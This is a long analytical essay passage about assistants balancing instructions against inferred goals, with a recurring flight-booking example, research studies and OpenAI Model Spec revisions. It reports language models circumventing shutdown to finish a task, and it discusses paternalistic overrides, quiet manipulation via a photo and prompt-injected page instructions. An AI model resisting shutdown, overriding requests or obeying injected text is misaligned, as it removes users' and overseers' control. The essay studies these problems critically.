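The obvious repair is to penalise overriding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a penalty for disabling the off switch as a possible extension of their game. In the flight example, a penalty of k changes the score for overriding to 30p − 20 − k, and the threshold rises to (19 + k)/20. With k equal to 1, the same as the penalty for asking, overriding can never beat asking. If the traveller gives a wrong answer one time in ten, k has to be 2. These penalties are small, so giving autonomy a little weight may be enough to prevent overriding when the assistant can ask.

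When the assistant can't ask the traveller, the penalty for overriding, k, has to be much larger. If the traveller is asleep and the fare is about to expire, the assistant must either override or comply, and k must be at least 10 to rule out an override. As in the earlier design that counted autonomy as one more value, a large enough gain still outweighs any fixed penalty. The value model estimates that gain, and a model with a sign error could produce any estimate. The penalty also gives the assistant a new reason to describe an override as an interpretation, which carries no penalty.

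### A fixed rule

Treating the instruction as a rule that no gain can outweigh avoids this. Benavoli and colleagues use *lexicographic* preferences, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The assistant would first compare its options by whether they follow the instruction, and would use the value model only to choose among those that do. It would not choose the 8:30, however much weight the value model gave to breakfast. Benavoli and colleagues developed the idea for shutdown instructions, after showing that a machine which adds a score for obeying to a score for the task can't be both useful and reliably easy to stop.

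*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference, a working off switch and truthfulness above the task in this way. It proves that a machine with this ranking accepts correction even in games like Garber's, where each side has private information. The guarantee doesn't depend on the machine being unsure what people want, so it still holds as the machine learns.

A fixed rule has to be built into the machine, not just written in its instructions. Benavoli and colleagues recount an experiment in which language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take precedence. Carey proposes a small separate module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.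 For a travel assistant, this could be a payment program that refuses to buy any flight the traveller hasn't named or approved, without having to judge the traveller's other preferences.

Under a fixed rule, the assistant obeys some orders it shouldn't. A blind person who tells a guide robot to cross the road may not know that a car is coming, just as the man in Mill's example doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. Writers on "intelligent disobedience" think a machine should refuse in such cases. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) would give machines more permission to disobey the more autonomy they already have. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models the person as a leader and the machine as a follower, adds that the machine must make its reasons clear or it will alienate the person it is protecting. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) also accepts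 refusals, but calls it irresponsible to deny people the last word in at least some situations, because machines are sometimes wrong.

These exceptions give an assistant little reason to change a booking. The guide robot stops at the kerb rather than walking its owner somewhere else. Unlike the robot, an assistant usually has time to ask first.

### Using goals to understand the order

A third design uses what the assistant knows about someone's goals to work out what they meant. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, CLIPS. It assumes that a person with a goal plans how they and the assistant can reach it together, carries out their own part and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a plan and estimates how likely the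 person's actions and words would be if they were following that plan, using a language model to score the words. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal, and takes the action with the least expected effort to reach the person's goal.

In one test, a player in a puzzle game asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers from the player's movements that they are heading for the yellow gem, and fetches the key that opens the way to it. When it can't determine which of two doors the player means, it opens the one that is useful for more of their likely goals. In a simulated house, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that they want three of each.

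Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with other methods on 30 problems from the game and showed the problems to 100 people. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

| Puzzle game | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
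| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading, done efficiently | n/a | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The literal assistant's plans were also about one and a half times as long. So an assistant that ignores people's goals serves them badly even when its only task is to follow instructions. GPT-4V, a language model that could read images, did worst, but it is long out of date and its failure is weak evidence about current models.

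The goals in these tests are immediate purposes, such as reaching a gem or laying a table. CLIPS does not assess whether the player should want the yellow gem, which makes it a safer model for a travel assistant than a robot that estimates everything its owner cares about. But it has two limitations. It can't ask questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to future work, and it considers every possible goal in turn, which is feasible only when there are few. Researchers are making progress on the second limitation. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when a machine should act and when it should ask, describes a system called AssistanceZero that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals.

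CLIPS could, however, ignore a person's words if it were sure enough of their goal, because its final step minimises the expected cost of reaching that goal. A designer who wanted it only to interpret requests would have to limit it to choosing among things the person could reasonably have meant, and adding to them where the goal requires it. In another of the tests, a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. The limit would allow this because the player still gets the key they asked for. It would rule out booking the 8:30 flight for a traveller who asked for the 6 a.m., however well the assistant understood why they were travelling.

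## Inferring people's motives from their behaviour

CLIPS can infer which gem a player wants because players walk towards it. An assistant that watches someone book dawn flights has much weaker evidence, since, as Gabriel pointed out, the same bookings fit several aims. Yet most of the evidence assistants have is behaviour, because people leave a record of nearly everything they do on a computer but seldom write down why.

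### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. It always reorders the milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they had been buying only a few small bags at a time. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones. It is doing well by the usual standard of machine learning, since it keeps predicting correctly what the owner will eat, but the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

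This is an *inversion problem*, because the designers have to infer a mental state, such as a preference, from data that contain only behaviour. Similarly, a submarine commander can't work out an object's distance from the time a sonar echo takes to return without knowing the speed of sound in water, and collecting more echoes doesn't supply that speed. Another year of data would improve the pantry's predictions of what its owner eats, but it wouldn't show what they would like to be eating. A pantry that threw out all the Doritos would also misjudge its owner, who wanted some.

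A company can build a product that people overuse even if it isn't greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a video platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each video, the impulsive side goes on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides, and leaves if it has had enough. Any videos the user watches after the thoughtful side has had enough are a waste of time, and there are p/(1 − p) of them per visit on average.

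Suppose someone wants to watch five videos, each worth 3 to them, and the time each one takes is worth 1. If p is 0, a visit is worth 15 − 5 = 10. One platform finds better videos, so the person wants to watch ten, and a visit is now worth 30 − 10 = 20. Another platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, which raises p to 5/6. The person also watches ten there, but five are unwanted, so the visit is worth 15 − 10 = 5. Both platforms have doubled the length of a visit. If the second platform keeps raising p, a visit will eventually be worth less than nothing. The thoughtful side, which decides whether to come at all, will then quit, and the platform's figures will collapse after rising steadily.

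The model treats the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones, so the doubts about whether people have stable values apply to it too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, but they think partial corrections are still worth making. They suggest giving more weight to deliberate behaviour than to automatic behaviour. They cite an audit of Facebook, whose feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. Its friend suggestions, which people consider more slowly, didn't show the same pattern. By the same reasoning, an assistant learns more from a flight the traveller chose after comparing six than from one they accepted with a tap.

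### Clicks and satisfaction

The best experimental evidence that people can click on one thing and prefer another comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people: the one the models predicted the person would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predicted articles differed.

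| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People given what they ideally wanted were also slightly more inclined to use the service again. But they enjoyed the article less, so whether they were more satisfied depends on the measure. The "actual" preferences came from a survey, and each person read only one article, so the experiment is an imperfect model of a feed trained on years of clicks.

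A study of a real feed found a smaller effect. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) showed 806 Twitter users the first ten tweets from the platform's engagement-based ranking, mixed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. On average, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Clicks therefore seem least reliable as a guide to what people want when the content makes them angry, and relying on clicks seems to do little harm elsewhere.

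Platforms' own experiments are more favourable to engagement ranking. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), users assigned to chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, for months or years afterwards. If returning is a thoughtful decision, as in the model, this favours engagement ranking. However, the rankings in those experiments also used signals other than predicted engagement, and people can return out of habit.

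### General User Models

A feed records only what someone does inside one app. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that can monitor everything on a person's screen. A language model uses screenshots, emails or notifications to write a general user model (GUM), which is a list of plain-English propositions about that person. Each proposition has a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the GUM might record with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need a suit. Each also has a decay score, so that "is eating ice cream" fades sooner than "is a PhD student". When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves similar propositions and rewrites them.

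Eighteen people let the system read 200 of their emails and then judged a sample of its propositions. They found 76% of them accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score. Shaikh and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated, based on a Brier score of 0.17. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. But giving every proposition the same 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18. In a second trial, the system watched five people's screens for five days. Accuracy was 79% and the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an assistant that might act on its guesses. Still, an assistant couldn't simply use these scores to calculate when to ask the user.

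The second trial also tested Gumbo, an assistant that uses the GUM to make suggestions. The GUM had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips. Gumbo suggested adjustments to the participant's honeymoon schedule, although it could have drawn up a new one. The participant was pleased that it hadn't tried to "redo the whole thing". Here a value model made an assistant more deferential because it included which decisions the person liked to make.

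### Behavior latticing

Most of a GUM's propositions describe what someone does or likes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, set out to infer the reasons. Their method, published in April 2026, uses GUM's screen recorder and then builds up a "lattice" in three layers:

1. A language model turns a day's screenshots into observations, such as that a student asked ChatGPT to rewrite a paragraph and then rejected the result as too pretentious.
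2. A reasoning model reads all of the day's observations together, and groups those that recur or conflict. For each group it writes an "insight", a short statement of what might be motivating the person, with links to the evidence.
3. The model then treats the daily insights as new observations and groups them across days. It notes where each resulting insight applies, since someone may be anxious about academic writing and relaxed about everything else.

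One observation can support several insights. An afternoon of administrative chores suggests overcommitment if the person has just volunteered for more work, and procrastination if they have a list of unfinished priorities. A GUM is less likely to make such connections because it compares a new proposition only with similar ones. The GUM inferred from one man's screen that he used a timer website in his work routine. The lattice inferred that his productivity tools showed an intention to work and that he often used them only after tasks had piled up.

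Two features of the method make overinterpretation more likely, and one participant called its results "dramatized". Its insights have no confidence scores, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. The prompt for the second layer also specifies at least three insights for any input and recommends looking for contradictions. Someone who spent a contented day doing one thing would presumably still get at least three.

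### What the ratings show

In the first evaluation, nine graduate students and researchers recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. Half of the 174 ratings were of insights and half were of GUM propositions. Participants thought the insights revealed much more about who they were than the GUM propositions did (1.17 against −0.37), but rated them as less accurate (1.30 against 1.72).

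Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper "without sacrificing accuracy", because a paired t-test on the accuracy ratings gave p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person giving many ratings, gave 0.09. But their appendix reports that a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.04. Together, these results are weak evidence that accuracy fell and no evidence that it stayed the same. The 95% confidence interval implied by the t-test runs from no loss to a loss of about 0.9 points. To show that the two methods were equally accurate, Zhao and colleagues would have had to decide in advance what difference was small enough to ignore, and then rule out anything larger.

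The second evaluation tested Dawn, an agent built to propose actions it could take based on the insights. Twelve students recorded their screens for at least four days. Dawn formed insights from the first three days and used the last to identify tasks the students were working on. The students then rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks. Half the actions came from Dawn and half from an agent that had the task's context but no insights. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored higher for addressing underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84, p = 0.01), and both agents' proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

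For example, when a student was writing a report on AI and social media, the agent without insights proposed an outline with suggested sources. Dawn had inferred that the student switched between apps when work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small tasks with breaks between them. The student rated this sensible idea highly. But Dawn considered only tasks that it had already judged would benefit from personal knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about the many tasks that wouldn't. The agents attempted a sample of the proposals and completed 72% of them, and the students thought the work was mediocre.

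Ratings like these can't establish that an insight is true, because people readily recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone, as they do with horoscopes. Most students, for example, would agree that they take on too much or rely on AI when short of time. Showing some participants insights about someone else would have tested for this, but neither evaluation did. The ratings also can't show that acting on an insight would help. The students rated proposals within days, and nobody checked whether the student with the report finished it sooner or was glad of the breaks.

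Even an accurate insight can lead to a bad conclusion. The system detected that one student's cooking with friends took time away from research, and treated this as a problem. The student wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" and decided that it wasn't. The system had found a real conflict between two things the student valued, but settled it in favour of research. An assistant that acted on such a conclusion would be choosing between someone's deep values based on a few days of screenshots.

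### The student and the homework

The main example in Zhao and colleagues' paper is a student who has ChatGPT do her computer science homework, although she wants to learn the subject. She has an overdue assignment on sorting and a newspaper article due within 24 hours, and she has been asking how to get into research. The lattice connects these into the insight that her other commitments keep getting in the way of learning. Suppose she now asks an assistant to finish the assignment.

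| What the assistant does | Effect on her request |
|---|---|
| Finishes it and explains each step | Serves it |
| Finishes it and offers to go through it with her on Saturday | Serves it, and she can ignore the offer |
| Asks whether she wants the solution or help working it out | Leaves the choice to her |
| Says that it will give hints but won't write the solution | Declines part of it openly |
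| Gives hints and implies that it can do no more | Overrides it |
| Moves her newspaper work to make room for studying | Overrides a decision she didn't ask it to revisit |

The first two responses use the insight in ways that cost her nothing. The question is worth asking once, particularly if she has never said how she wants help with coursework. The open refusal is paternalistic if the only reason for it is that she ought to learn. (If the course forbids AI-written homework, that is a separate reason to refuse, and it would apply equally to a student who hated the subject.)

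Moving the newspaper work is the easiest of these to mistake for help. The paper's illustration includes an agent that protects learning time in the student's calendar, and Dawn could write to people's calendars. The student may well be grateful for the change if she has asked the agent to manage her week. If she hasn't, the agent has decided for her that sorting algorithms matter more than the newspaper, and the insight doesn't support that. She might have taught herself to sort lists years ago, or regard the newspaper as the best thing she does at university.

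The evaluation of Dawn doesn't help choose between these responses, because none of the students had asked Dawn for anything. They compared two unsolicited proposals, which they could accept or ignore. The evaluation is good evidence for using insights to make suggestions, but not for changing what an assistant does when someone has made a request.

### Asking instead

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking people what they care about, but Zhao and colleagues say that people often can't put their motives into words. Comments from some of their participants support this. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the conclusion inferred about them. Inference also spares people a long questionnaire.

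But inference is still a poor substitute for asking. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 42 people keep daily logs for four to six weeks and answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Fifty-four language models then tried to predict the answers. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right. The best model got 55.0% from the logs alone, and 73.2% when it also had a description of the person and a vague summary of their answers. These figures may overstate how well models can infer preferences, because about half of the events in the logs were synthetic, and the researchers wrote some of them to reflect people's preferences. The test also scored "I don't know" as a failure and didn't let models ask questions, whereas an assistant could ask the person and get an answer in seconds.

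Asking people what they want can also change what they get. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own taste, and their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random orderings did. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that asks people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. Content its users had said they wanted more of made up 49.3% of what they saw, compared with 20.3% for a group without the prompts. The system did no better at removing what they wanted to avoid, and the rise in how well they thought they had spent their time wasn't statistically significant. Stated preferences also have biases. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the Twitter users' tweets by stated preference, the feeds became less angry, mostly because they left out the other political side.

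Asking people about their lives and observing their behaviour work better together. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue that more data can't always settle what someone's behaviour means. A person who compares rents and looks up schools in another city may be trying to save money, to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where they no longer belong. Their system, Tempo, starts with twelve questions about the person's roles, routines and sources of stress. It then infers long-term goals from screenshots and shows them to the person, who can rewrite them. Fourteen people used it for a week and rated the accuracy of its goals at an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. The opening questions improved the individual goals.

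Sapkota and colleagues didn't compare Tempo with an assistant that asks a question at the moment of a request, which is the comparison that matters most for the 6 a.m. flight. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such questions helped most when preferences were hard to infer. One of Gumbo's users also wished it had checked its less confident guesses before acting on them. The answers would still need updating over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals shift over months, while most methods for language models assume they stay fixed. Dawn's system observed one student only during spring break, and she didn't recognise herself in the result.

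An inference can also be a good way to start a conversation. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose algorithms as "thought partners" that help people bring their choices and considered judgments into line with each other, as an alternative to nudging everyone the same way. An assistant might tell the traveller that they have missed five breakfasts this month and ask whether they are happy with that. The traveller could reply that it was a busy month, which the assistant would have taken longer to learn by observation.

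### Consent and correction

*Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) notes that designers can model users without their explicit consent. Users of the research systems all gave consent first, but people who agree to a screen recorder can't know what a system will infer from it. Their consent also weakens if they forget about the recorder, as two of Gumbo's five users sometimes did. And it doesn't cover the friends whose messages appear on their screens.

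Shaikh and colleagues tried to address this with an audit step based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Before storing anything, the system checks whether the user would expect it to be stored. Participants still flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violations, including some that named their friends. Another participant objected that the system had treated a sensitive topic as acceptable to record because they had discussed it with other people, and wanted to inspect the audit itself.

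All of Gumbo's users could see, edit and delete what it had inferred about them, and the lattice links each insight to the evidence behind it. Both features are useful, but how a system handles corrections matters more. When a user rates or comments on one of Gumbo's suggestions, the system treats the feedback as more evidence to be weighed. Tempo gives the user's edits authority by treating them as constraints on everything it infers afterwards. If the traveller deletes "puts work before family", a system that treats the deletion only as evidence may restore the inference after the next dawn flight.

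People should also be able to delete statements that are true, though the case for this is less obvious. The GUMs correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix bugs in their research. Deleting these statements would make the model less accurate, but the model exists to help the person, and someone may reasonably prefer slightly worse help to an assistant that keeps a record of their failings. They may also want the help without seeing the statements. One participant would have hidden any statement about their abilities, even a true one, and seen only the suggestions. Others enjoyed reading theirs, and one felt "validated" by a statement about the stress of unread email. Because people differ in this, the choice should be theirs. They should be able to delete a statement as well as hide it, since the assistant may still act on a hidden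 one.

Correction also matters for security. One GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of its owner's interests and assigned that inference fairly high confidence. Anyone who can put text on a person's screen, such as an airline sending a newsletter, can therefore try to change what that person's assistant infers about them. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. This would catch crude attacks, but the system would also question users whenever they changed.

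### Using the model to persuade

Knowledge of someone's motives is as useful for influencing them as for helping them. The lattice inferred that one student judged himself by likes, rankings and his peers' salaries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a social media filter could use this kind of insight to show someone fewer boastful posts. An advertiser could use it to sell the student a course by telling him how much its graduates earn. For this reason, Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping such models on people's own devices and auditing any outside access. These measures protect people from advertisers, but an assistant could still use the models to try to change people's minds for their own good.

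Suppose the assistant books the 6 a.m. flight whenever the traveller asks, but has learned that they feel guilty about missing breakfast with their child. If it added a photo of the child to the confirmation page, the traveller would probably switch to the 8:30 more often, even though the assistant hadn't overridden a request or said anything false. Mentioning the breakfast once would give the traveller a reason to weigh, but the photo would influence them whether or not they had already weighed it. A fair test is whether the assistant could tell the traveller why it added the photo and still expect it to work.

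## What developers tell assistants to do

Whether an assistant mentions the breakfast, adds the photo or quietly changes the flight depends largely on how its developer trained it. Some developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's Model Spec does this mostly through explicit rules with worked examples, one of them about booking a trip. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec, and in its own tests it measured GPT-5.4 Thinking's overall compliance at 87%. The version of 27 October 2025 has detailed rules for assistants that spend money and send messages, and a revision of 29 October 2026 changed some of them.

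### Levels of authority

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Example for a travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Stay within the limits the traveller agreed to |
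| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages that can vary with the product or the user's age | Follow stricter rules with a 15-year-old |
| Developer | The company whose product runs on the model | Book only airlines on the employer's list |
| User | The traveller | Book the 6 a.m. |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Don't swear |

Web pages, quoted text and the output of other software have no authority over the assistant unless a higher instruction gives them some. The assistant can learn from an airline's page that the 6 a.m. flight has sold out, but it shouldn't apply for a credit card just because the page contains an instruction to do so.

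Context alone can override a guideline, and that context may include the user's history. OpenAI classes as many instructions as possible as guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". This gives a value model a formal role in adjusting defaults. If the default is a detailed answer and the assistant knows that the traveller skims long messages, it can be brief without being told. It can't use the same knowledge to override "book the 6 a.m.", because that is the user's instruction, not a default.

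When the same person gives two conflicting instructions, the later one takes precedence, as in agency law. A traveller who told the assistant on Sunday to refuse dawn flights can therefore undo this on Monday night by asking for one. One of OpenAI's examples suggests how to make the Sunday instruction hold. A developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions, and the model should keep to this even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. A travel app could likewise store the Sunday instruction as a developer instruction, along with the traveller's chosen procedure for lifting it.

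The app's developer could also ban dawn flights for people who never asked for a ban. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, trusting that products with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Competition gives some protection to a traveller who chose the app, but very little to one whose employer chose it.

### Intent, goals and objections

OpenAI asks the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Someone who pastes in an error message without comment presumably wants an explanation. The model should also consider how to help people with their long-term goals, but it must never pursue goals on its own "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the model can suggest ways to raise the matter but may not message the peer itself. Similarly, an assistant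 could suggest that the traveller ask the client for a later start, but it could not email the client itself, even if the client would have been happy to wait.

A related rule, "No other objectives", limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions. It may not try to earn money for OpenAI, keep itself running, or enforce laws or morality. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. They mainly want coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may still be enough. The model uses what it knows about the user to inform their decision, but leaves the decision to them.

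When a request goes against someone's best interests, "as reasonably inferred from the context", the model may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, but it should then respect the person's final decision. This rule allows an objection but doesn't require one. An assistant that knew about the child's birthday and booked the 6 a.m. without comment would not have broken it, although a good employee would have said something.

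OpenAI also tells its models to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This assumption may help only with ambiguous instructions. It would rarely settle anything for the traveller, who could pursue self-actualisation at the breakfast table or in the client's office.

### Scope of autonomy

An assistant that arranges a whole trip can't ask about every step. OpenAI therefore requires the assistant and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*. It covers which tasks the assistant may take on, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask.

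In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before buying anything, the assistant says it will book flights from San Francisco, three nights in a hotel, and transfers. It says it is assuming the flights should be non-stop, proposes to spend at most $4,000 and finish within 24 hours, and asks for corrections.

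The preference for non-stop flights is a guess about what the traveller cares about, and they see it before any money is spent. OpenAI wants the scope to settle the most important uncertainties about a person's "goals and values". Here, that probably means asking whether the traveller needs to be home for breakfast on Tuesday and Wednesday, and leaving the choice of seat until later. OpenAI also warns against scopes that are too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial action may get used to confirming everything.

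Once the user has agreed to a scope, the assistant must keep to it. "No exceptions apply", even if leaving the scope seems best for the user. The assistant can only describe the better option and ask for permission. This rule resembles the fixed rules that Benavoli and colleagues proposed, since no expected benefit justifies breaking it.

OpenAI wants software to be able to enforce the limits too. Each scope should have a record with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. It should also have a timer, and when the timer runs out, the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. Any agent the assistant delegates to must stay within the same limits. A payment program can compare a fare with the maximum cost without any information about the traveller. But the record also has a free-text field, and no simple program can check whether a booking complies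 with "keep my mornings free if you can".

Even within the scope of a request, the assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead and wait for an answer. A traveller who hasn't decided between two flights might want a refundable ticket.

### The flight under the October 2025 rules

The table shows what these rules imply for several versions of the flight. The last column gives the judgement they leave to the assistant.

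| Situation | What the rules imply | What the assistant must judge |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller asks for the 6 a.m., which arrives in time | Book it, perhaps after raising an objection | Whether a missed breakfast is worth mentioning |
| The 6 a.m. now lands after the meeting | Ask before buying | Whether the meeting is the reason for the trip |
| The traveller has heard about the 8:30 and still wants the 6 a.m. | Book the 6 a.m. | Almost nothing |
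| The traveller says "sort out Tuesday for me" | Agree on tasks, a budget and when to check back | Which parts of Tuesday they mean |
| The 6 a.m. costs $20 more than the agreed limit | Ask for a higher limit | Nothing |
| The traveller has a 6 a.m. ticket and is asleep, and the airline offers a free change to the 8:30 for one hour | Leave the ticket alone | Whether the offer is worth a message that might wake them |

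The rules are strictest about spending and about decisions the traveller has already made. They leave more room for judgement about whether a request means what it appears to mean. In October 2025, OpenAI listed instructions "suspected to be mistaken" among those that a model need not follow. Its examples are a forgotten "not", contradictory details and malicious text that a user has pasted by accident. They don't support treating a request for a dawn flight as a mistake because the traveller values breakfast. When a model suspects a mistake, it should also lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences, so even an assistant that wrongly suspected one should ask about the 6 a.m. flight rather than swap it. If the action matters less, such as moving a reminder, the assistant might not ask, and the traveller might never notice the change.

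The rule on objections also doesn't specify how many times an assistant may object. Respecting a final decision presumably means not arguing after it, but the assistant has to recognise when a decision is final. "Fine, the 6 a.m. then" could mean that the traveller has decided or that they are hoping to be talked out of it. An assistant that can't tell should treat the decision as final, since a traveller who wants to be talked out of it can still say so.

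### What OpenAI tightened during 2025

The version that OpenAI published in February 2025 barred models from pursuing goals that weren't "directly stated or implied" by their instructions. By October the wording had changed to "logically dictated", which is narrower. Under the earlier wording, an assistant that knows about the sleep resolution could argue that a request for a flight implies a wish to arrive rested, and that moving the departure serves this wish. But a request for the 6 a.m. flight doesn't logically dictate a good night's sleep, only finding a seat and paying for it. An assistant can't apply the new wording completely strictly, because it has to choose a seat and the request doesn't dictate which one. The wording works best as a limit on the goals an assistant may adopt, with more freedom over the details.

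The rules on scope and side effects date from September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, they followed the release of ChatGPT Agent, which could take actions in the world. If an assistant that only writes text gives the traveller bad advice about the 6 a.m. departure, the traveller still has to act on it. Once the assistant can pay for a ticket, its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them. OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant working under a contract that defines the job.

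In the same month, OpenAI added the rule against other objectives and renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root". Until then, the messages that OpenAI sends to a model, which users may never see, had the same authority as the highest rules in the Spec. They have ranked below those rules since, so OpenAI could not use a hidden message to authorise an assistant to go beyond the scope a traveller had agreed to.

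OpenAI loosened one rule in October 2025. In the February version, text from a web page or another program had authority only if a higher instruction explicitly granted it. The October version allows this authority to be implicit when it fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. So when a company's booking site requires a cost code, the assistant can enter one, but it also has to judge which pages to obey. In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker has altered a company's internal page of security instructions to include an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this is odd and ask.

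### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand human intentions and values to judge well where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision groups the rules under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI directly addresses the danger that a model that understands people's values better has more opportunity to act on those values instead of on what people ask for.

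*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should instead consider how the person might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and raise these points when appropriate. In OpenAI's example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help them reflect, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision they have made.

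On this approach, the assistant uses Railton's idea of a fully informed self only to choose what to mention. If the traveller's informed self would prefer the 8:30, the assistant tells the actual traveller about it. The assistant doesn't have to settle whether the informed self has any authority, because it doesn't act until the actual traveller agrees.

Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. This goes further than the earlier version, which permitted the model to push back. It could make an assistant tiresome for someone who often books flights late at night, since the assistant might expect regret every time. The assistant should treat the traveller's earlier answers as evidence. If they have confirmed five late bookings and been content with all of them, it probably doesn't need to ask about the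 sixth.

The rule on side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but the move may make little difference, because users could already accept particular side effects when they agreed to a scope. It also fits the rest of the design, because a traveller who wants an assistant to buy non-refundable tickets without fuss is risking their own money.

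New guidance covers how ChatGPT may use memories of earlier conversations. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who tells ChatGPT in one conversation that they are pregnant and in another asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. ChatGPT should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. Similarly, an assistant that asks the traveller's client for a later meeting should not explain that the absences have upset the child.

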